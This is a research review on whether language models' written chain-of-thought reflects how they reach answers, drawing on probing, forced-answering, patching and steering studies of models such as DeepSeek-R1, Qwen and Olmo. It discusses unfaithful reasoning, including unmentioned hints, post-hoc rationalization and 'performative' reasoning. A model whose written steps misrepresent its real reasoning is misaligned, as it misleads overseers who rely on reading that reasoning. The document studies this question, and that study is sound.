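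At the end of the reasoning, a probe could also identify the hinted option in Qwen and Gemma more than 86% of the time, even in responses that had not followed the hint. In Qwen's layer 20, on one set of questions, the probe's accuracy started at 0.99, fell in the middle of the reasoning to near the 0.25 expected from guessing, and returned to 0.95 at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the prompt states the hint, so the probe may be detecting a copy that the model doesn't use, and they leave open whether the information it detects affects the answer.

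The Alignment Forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes a different explanation for such cases, in which a hint slightly raises the chance of each sentence that favours the hinted answer, so the model reaches that answer gradually. The researchers tested this on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B had written under the influence of a hint it never mentioned. They moved the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. For example, moving 8 of 30 sentences might raise the rate from 10% to 30%.

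This shows that the text can move a model toward B without the hint, but not that it did so for the model that wrote it. A model whose answer was fixed at B from the start would also write arguments for B, and those would have the same effect in a new prompt. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat every unmentioned hint as a sign of rationalization. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that tests based on hints make written reasoning look less faithful than it is.

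In at least one case, researchers traced a model's reasoning back to a suggested answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes how the model was asked to check a proposed solution to a problem. The solution was wrong, but the model's written steps supported it, and the attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from it.

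### What would show rationalization

Post-hoc rationalization makes two causal claims. The early answer has to cause the final one, and the written steps must not. A probe on the activations before the reasoning tests neither, and most of the experiments above test one at best. Suppose a model is about to reason its way to "Paris" in the Lyon question. An experimenter could replace its early answer with "Tokyo", at the last token before the reasoning and nowhere else, while keeping the original text of the steps. Separately, the experimenter could keep the early answer and change the steps so that they lead to Tokyo. The outcomes would distinguish three explanations:

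| Source of the final answer | Early answer swapped, steps kept | Steps changed, early answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| The early answer (rationalization) | Tokyo | Paris |
| The written steps | Paris | Tokyo |
| A fresh attempt at the question after the steps | Paris | Paris |

The second row includes cases where an early answer biases the reasoning. If the model leans towards B, writes arguments for B and then follows them, the early answer affects the final answer only through the written steps. The first test therefore has to hold the text fixed. If the model could write new steps after the swap, an answer of "Tokyo" would fit either of the first two rows.

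The third row shows why it isn't enough to find that the written steps don't affect the answer. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) reports that answers were often causally independent of the written reasoning, even after attempts to penalize unfaithful reasoning. That would meet the second condition, but the model may have worked out those answers only at the end of the reasoning.

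The fixed text also has to stop before it states the answer, or the model may copy that answer from the text, as in Garcia's experiments. If the swap has no effect, the experimenter may have missed another copy of the early answer elsewhere in the prompt.

By this standard, Cox and colleagues come closest to showing rationalization on questions of social acceptability. Their probe predicts those answers almost perfectly, removing the reasoning changes at most 2% of them, and 62–90% stay the same when the reasoning points the other way. To show rationalization, they would still need a swap made only before the reasoning begins. On anachronisms, only 22–48% of answers stay the same when the reasoning is false, so the written steps can clearly determine the answer.

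Written steps can correctly describe how a model reached its answer even if they are proven to be a rationalization. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* notes, citing an earlier argument, that a causal path from question to reasoning to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning. For example, a model could go from Lyon to France to Paris in a single pass and then write down exactly those steps. Proof of rationalization also would not show that the model had recalled "Paris", because it could have computed the early answer.

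## Answers that can be read while the reasoning is being written

Once a model starts writing its reasoning, an experimenter can track its answer at each step. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four answer options three times. A probe favoured option B with over 90% confidence from the end of the prompt onward. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding when a probe can already predict its final answer from its activations with high confidence.

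### Three ways to follow an answer

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They took questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Both exams offer four options. At points throughout each response, they predicted the letter the model would finally choose, using three methods:

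1. An attention probe reads the activations at one layer for all the tokens so far. It learns how much weight to give each token, combines the activations using those weights, and classifies the result.
2. Forced answering cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose a letter at once. Doing this after every step gives a series of answers, an "answer trajectory" in the terms of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026).
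3. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and predicts the letter, or abstains if the text doesn't yet lean towards one.

On R1's MMLU responses, the attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe on single tokens scored 31.9%, little better than chance, so a study using only linear probes would have found almost nothing. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, but this is a weak control because such a probe would fail to predict the real answers even if it were able to solve the questions itself.

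To measure how performative the reasoning is, Boppana and colleagues compare how fast two methods improve over the course of a response. They divide each response into twentieths, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and average

performativity = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs from 80% to 100% over the response and the monitor's from 20% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so performativity is 0.6. If both climb from 30% to 100%, it is 0. The second column of results uses forced answers in place of the probe:

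| Model and exam | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often performative on easy questions and genuine on hard ones. The difference between easy and hard questions is large for R1 but only about two to one for GPT-OSS.

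The measure compares how fast the probe and the monitor improve and ignores the gap between them, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead throughout would score 0. The monitor is also at a disadvantage because it must not solve the question itself and must abstain when unsure, while the probe always guesses. A low monitor score early on shows only that no explicit answer has appeared in the text yet.

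### Doubts, reversals and early exits

R1 expressed doubt less often when the probe was confident of its answer throughout, so its doubt may not be purely performative, even if its reasoning on easy questions is. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark each step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These responses had 0.020 marked moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

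These moments are about twice as common in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot, so the abstract's "almost exclusively" is too strong. Written doubt is some evidence of real uncertainty, but a model also writes "wait" when the probe's reading is steady. It is even less clear whether the doubt appears close to the shift. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and it depended on the choice of window and threshold.

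In one response, the text and the probe do switch answers together. The question asks what a print statement outputs in Python 3, and R1 at first leans towards the answer that would be right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rises to 90%. At step 38, R1 writes about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switch to another option. So R1's answer can still change after the probe reaches 90% confidence.

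The probe's confidence is nonetheless accurate on average, so it can be used to stop a model early. On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and taking the probe's choice saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.) Even on GPQA-Diamond, where the reasoning counts as genuine, half of the text could therefore be skipped with little loss of accuracy. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe in reinforcement learning to train models to leave out what they write after a forced answer would already be right.

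### Does an early answer mean a recalled one?

Boppana and colleagues suggest that the probe finds R1's answers early on MMLU because the questions mainly require recall, whereas GPQA-Diamond requires several reasoning steps. They consider this likely but did not test it. R1 could also have computed the answers before it began to write. They could check by changing the numbers in easy MMLU calculations, so that the right answer is new, and seeing whether the probe still finds it early.

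The effect of model size is just as ambiguous. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU starts near chance and rises mostly in the second half of the response, while in the full model the probe is accurate almost from the start. Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's stored knowledge, but a larger model can also compute more in one pass, as Lanham and colleagues' results on sums suggest.

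Early answers also occur where recall is unlikely, as in forecasting. A model can't have stored the outcome of a future event, though it may have stored somebody's opinion about it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that when a model was forced to answer forecasting questions early, its answer was the same 67% of the time as the one it usually reached by reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

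Addition is a clearer case. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave versions of Olmo 3 7B a set of 64 two-digit and 36 four-digit sums. Two versions got 99% and 98% right with no written reasoning. Dalton also searched the public data from the later stages of training and found 76 of 98 two-digit sums but only one of 98 four-digit sums. The models may therefore have stored many of the two-digit sums. The search didn't cover pretraining, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so most of the four-digit sums were probably new to the models. Each version got at least 34 of the 36 four-digit sums right, and almost certainly computed most of those answers before writing any reasoning.

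### The next name or the final answer

It isn't always clear which answer a probe is reading. Suppose a model is about to write "It can't be Tokyo, so it must be Paris". Just before "Tokyo", its activations have to contain the information needed to produce that word, so a probe for answers could detect Tokyo.

Han and colleagues separated the two by training two probes at the same tokens. One predicted the candidate the model would name next, and the other predicted its final answer. In their synthetic task, the model follows a chain of rules to choose among several candidates. They picked the token just before a response first named a wrong candidate, and used only responses that had not yet named the right one. Guessing rates are in brackets:

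| Model | Responses | Candidate named next | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe can read the next name almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the final answer is close to chance. The gap is about 0.70 after subtracting the guessing rates. The final answer becomes readable only when the model is about to write it. The probe scores 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appears in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before.

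The final-answer probe could detect a weak signal. When Han and colleagues added the right candidate's vector to the activations at a tenth of full strength, the probe's score rose to 0.317, and at a thirtieth it was 0.249. The model's own signal could still be too faint for this probe, or take a form it doesn't detect.

They also found a case where the final answer was easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with reasoning switched on, and they used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. At tokens where the next option to be mentioned was not the model's final choice, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8 points and the next-mention probe by 23.0. Before the response had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was already 40.2 points above the baseline.

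This experiment also gives evidence that the attention probe reads the model's answer rather than solving the questions itself. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong letter 79.8% of the time and the right letter 11.5% of the time.

The two experiments differ in model, task, tokens and type of probe, so we don't know what reverses the result. Han and colleagues tried to run a matched comparison, but the next-mention probes failed to train on the synthetic task. The size of the difference on MMLU is also hard to interpret, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next mention keeps changing. Still, the result supports Boppana and colleagues' claim that an early probe on multiple-choice exams can read the final answer and not just the next word. It doesn't show that the model has settled on that answer.

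Han and colleagues used steering to test whether these signals affect the answer. To check the method, they first steered at the point where the model writes its answer, where an effect should be easy to produce. None of 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from the steering. They then replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model named the other candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random place in the response. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

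The first result is largely expected, since the activation just before a word has to determine that word. The second suggests that naming a candidate commits the model to very little. But the model could still read the rules and its earlier steps after the swap, so it had ample opportunity to recover.

### Available is not the same as settled

Every carry in Dalton's sums is known in advance, which allows a closer look at how a model settles on an answer. The study compares three versions of Olmo 3: one trained to imitate example responses, one further trained on preferences between responses, and the final one, also trained with reinforcement learning on checked answers.

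Linear probes found similar information about carries in the first (imitation) and final versions. At the end of the prompt, they predicted the carry into a column with 71.1% accuracy in the imitation version and 73.8% in the final version. Always guessing the more common value would give 57.3%. Two thirds of the way through the reasoning, the probes' accuracy was close to that baseline, at 57.2% and 60.8%.

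None of Dalton's attempts to change a carry worked. Steering along the probe's direction had no measurable effect. Swapping a trained subspace, using a variant of DAS, produced the predicted sum in 1.6% of 64 pairs in the imitation version and 12.5% in the final version. Patching the activations of eight tokens never produced the predicted sum. The model may not use the carry in the form the probes detect, or these methods may have intervened in the wrong place.

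The versions differed in how useful the text they wrote was. Dalton gave each version the other's complete reasoning, up to just before the answer. The two versions got 89% and 91% right with reasoning from the imitation version, and 96% and 95% with reasoning from the final version. Later training therefore seems to have improved what the model writes more than how it uses the text.

These are the same 100 sums that the models solved 98–99% of the time with no reasoning, so the written reasoning slightly lowered accuracy here. On ten of them, both versions could answer correctly without reasoning, but the imitation version had written reasoning that led to a wrong answer. When given that reasoning, the imitation version gave the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times.

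Dalton also forced an answer after every step, on a set of four- and six-digit sums. An answer counts as settled at the first step from which every forced answer is right. If the forced answers are right, wrong, wrong, right and right, the answer settles at the fourth step. In many responses, the forced answer was right at first, became wrong after the first few steps and became right again near the end. Across all combinations of the version that wrote the text and the version that read it, at most 18.8% of answers had settled halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44.4% had settled 80% of the way through. Answers settled late in all three versions, despite the carry information at the start.

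Forced answering may cause part of this dip. A model made to answer right after writing "7 + 5 = 12" may give 12 or some other partial result. Dalton therefore warns against concluding that the model has lost the answer. Partial results rarely appear among the options in a multiple-choice exam, which may be one reason R1's forced answers on MMLU look steadier.

Garcia likewise found that fewer than 5% of answers were fixed early while models generated their solutions, even though the same models readily copied an answer line from a finished text. How early an answer appears seems to depend a good deal on the task and on how the experimenter asks for it.

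### Testing whether a written step matters

Following an answer over time can't show whether the written steps produce it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests whether they do by patching the activations over a step while leaving its text unchanged. The questions are chains of two to six look-ups among invented names. All the facts are in the prompt, and the model has to write the result of each look-up as a numbered step.

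In terms of the Lyon question, the method works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model writes "Step 1: France" and goes on to "Paris".
2. The experimenter changes one fact in the prompt, so that Lyon is in Japan, and saves the activations where the model now writes "Japan".
3. In the patched run, the prompt and the text are the original ones. The experimenter puts the saved activations over the word "France" at one layer and lets the model continue.
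4. If the model now answers "Tokyo", the content of the step reached the answer.

The prompt also contains the facts needed to get from the substituted name to its own final answer, so each patch predicts one particular wrong answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B at layer 8 of 36:

| Intervention | Predicted answer appears |
|---|---|
| Editing the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patching the fact in the prompt | 83% |
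| Patching the written step | 76.9% |
| Patching the same activations at a random place | 11.3% |
| Patching after the answer | 0% |

The model uses the content of about three quarters of the written steps by this test, which is strong evidence against rationalization on these questions. Patching at layer 20 or later has no effect, presumably because information from the step has already reached the following tokens at lower layers.

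Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less, at a rate of 54.8% overall. Its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. The smaller model produced a correct, properly formatted solution to only 120 of the 250 questions, so its figures are based on less data.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much a model relies on its steps, by 11.4 points on average and by 20.2 points on the shortest questions. The gap could also arise because their patch understates that reliance. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where later tokens can still read it, while a text edit replaces the word at every layer. Even patching the fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, less often than the text edit. The true figure could well lie between the two methods' estimates.

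A step can also look unimportant because another step repeats its content, much as backup heads can mask the effect of ablating a head. Dalton prevented the final version of Olmo 3 from attending to a step that applied a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". This disrupted the answer hardly more than hiding a random step. The previous step usually states the carry too, so Dalton then hid both. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when Dalton hid a random pair of steps. But other digits also changed, so losing the carry probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

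### Do later steps matter less?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how the importance of a step depends on its position. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and measured the margin m between the logit of the right answer and the highest other logit:

NLDD = 100 × (clean m − corrupted m) / |clean m|

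NLDD stands for normalized logit difference decay. If the corruption lowers the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it raises the margin to 6, the score is −50. (They first divide both margins by a constant that differs between models, but it cancels out of the formula.) The table shows their results for logic puzzles with invented words and for GSM8K word problems:

| Model | Accuracy, logic | NLDD, logic | Accuracy, GSM8K | NLDD, GSM8K |
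|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 20.6 | 100% | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100% | 84.3 | 100% | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | −52.5 | 100% | 61.5 |

Three models that are almost equally accurate on the logic puzzles respond very differently to a corrupted step. Accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of how much a model relies on its reasoning.

Ye and colleagues also report that corrupting a step does the most damage 70–85% of the way through the text, a point they call the "reasoning horizon". They say later steps contribute little or even do harm. In their detailed results, the most important step varies more widely, from the fifth of eight to the last of sixteen. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on the logic puzzles, it is the last step, so there are no later steps that could matter less. The researchers also acknowledge that a late step could score low simply because the earlier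 steps were already sufficient.

The layout of the text also matters, so a horizon found in one format may not hold in another. In Garcia's synthetic problems, the quantities come first and the last steps don't repeat the answer. Corrupting the first third of those solutions lowered accuracy by 77 points.

Gemma's negative score is the most surprising result. Corrupting the reasoning text changes its margin by half, so the text clearly affects the answer. Ye and colleagues nevertheless interpret the score as post-hoc rationalization, in which the model computes the answer in advance and the reasoning only interferes with it. The corruptions may also favour some answers. One of their examples changes "every" to "no", which could push a model towards "False", the right answer to their example question. This is at most part of the explanation, because the same corruptions lowered the other models'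 margins.

### Reasoning that helps a model remember

Written reasoning steps can also help a model recall a fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, a Google study, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B two sets of simple factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Most of the questions ask for a single fact, so there is little to work out.

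Part of the benefit comes from the extra forward passes. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Such filler made no difference in the older model that Lanham and colleagues tested.

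Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so on a single attempt the filler provided most of the gain. Over many attempts, ordinary reasoning did clearly better, and longer filler eventually made the results worse.

The rest of the benefit comes from related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning and worked much better than filler of the same length.

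One question asks for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model wrongly answers Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it lists the kings in order and correctly answers Birendra. It also answers Birendra without reasoning if the prompt lists the first nine kings, but with filler it names the seventh king. Gekhman and Herzig (2026) compare the first nine kings to a warm-up in *Thinking to recall*, a plain-language account of the study.

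The example involves more than recall, since the model also has to continue a list and stop at the right place. The experiment may also overstate how much the facts help. The filter removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but it didn't remove every mention of the answer, so the right name could remain among the facts.

Other studies also suggest that reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly, compared with 5–15% of those it hasn't stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that the reasoning needn't be a deduction, or even make sense to a reader, as long as it brings up the memory. It also reports that reinforcement learning can make models better at using reasoning this way.

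The same process can cause a model to answer wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.4% of answers right on one set of questions and 71.1% on the other when every fact in its reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% and 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Among responses to the same question, the gap is smaller but in the same direction, though this doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

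A list of kings changes which answer the model gives, so it is not a rationalization, but it is not a calculation like column addition either. These results also weaken the idea that recall explains R1's early answers on MMLU. A model may need no reasoning to choose a familiar fact from four options, but when a fact is hard to retrieve, the answer can depend on what the model writes first, even if the question requires only recall.
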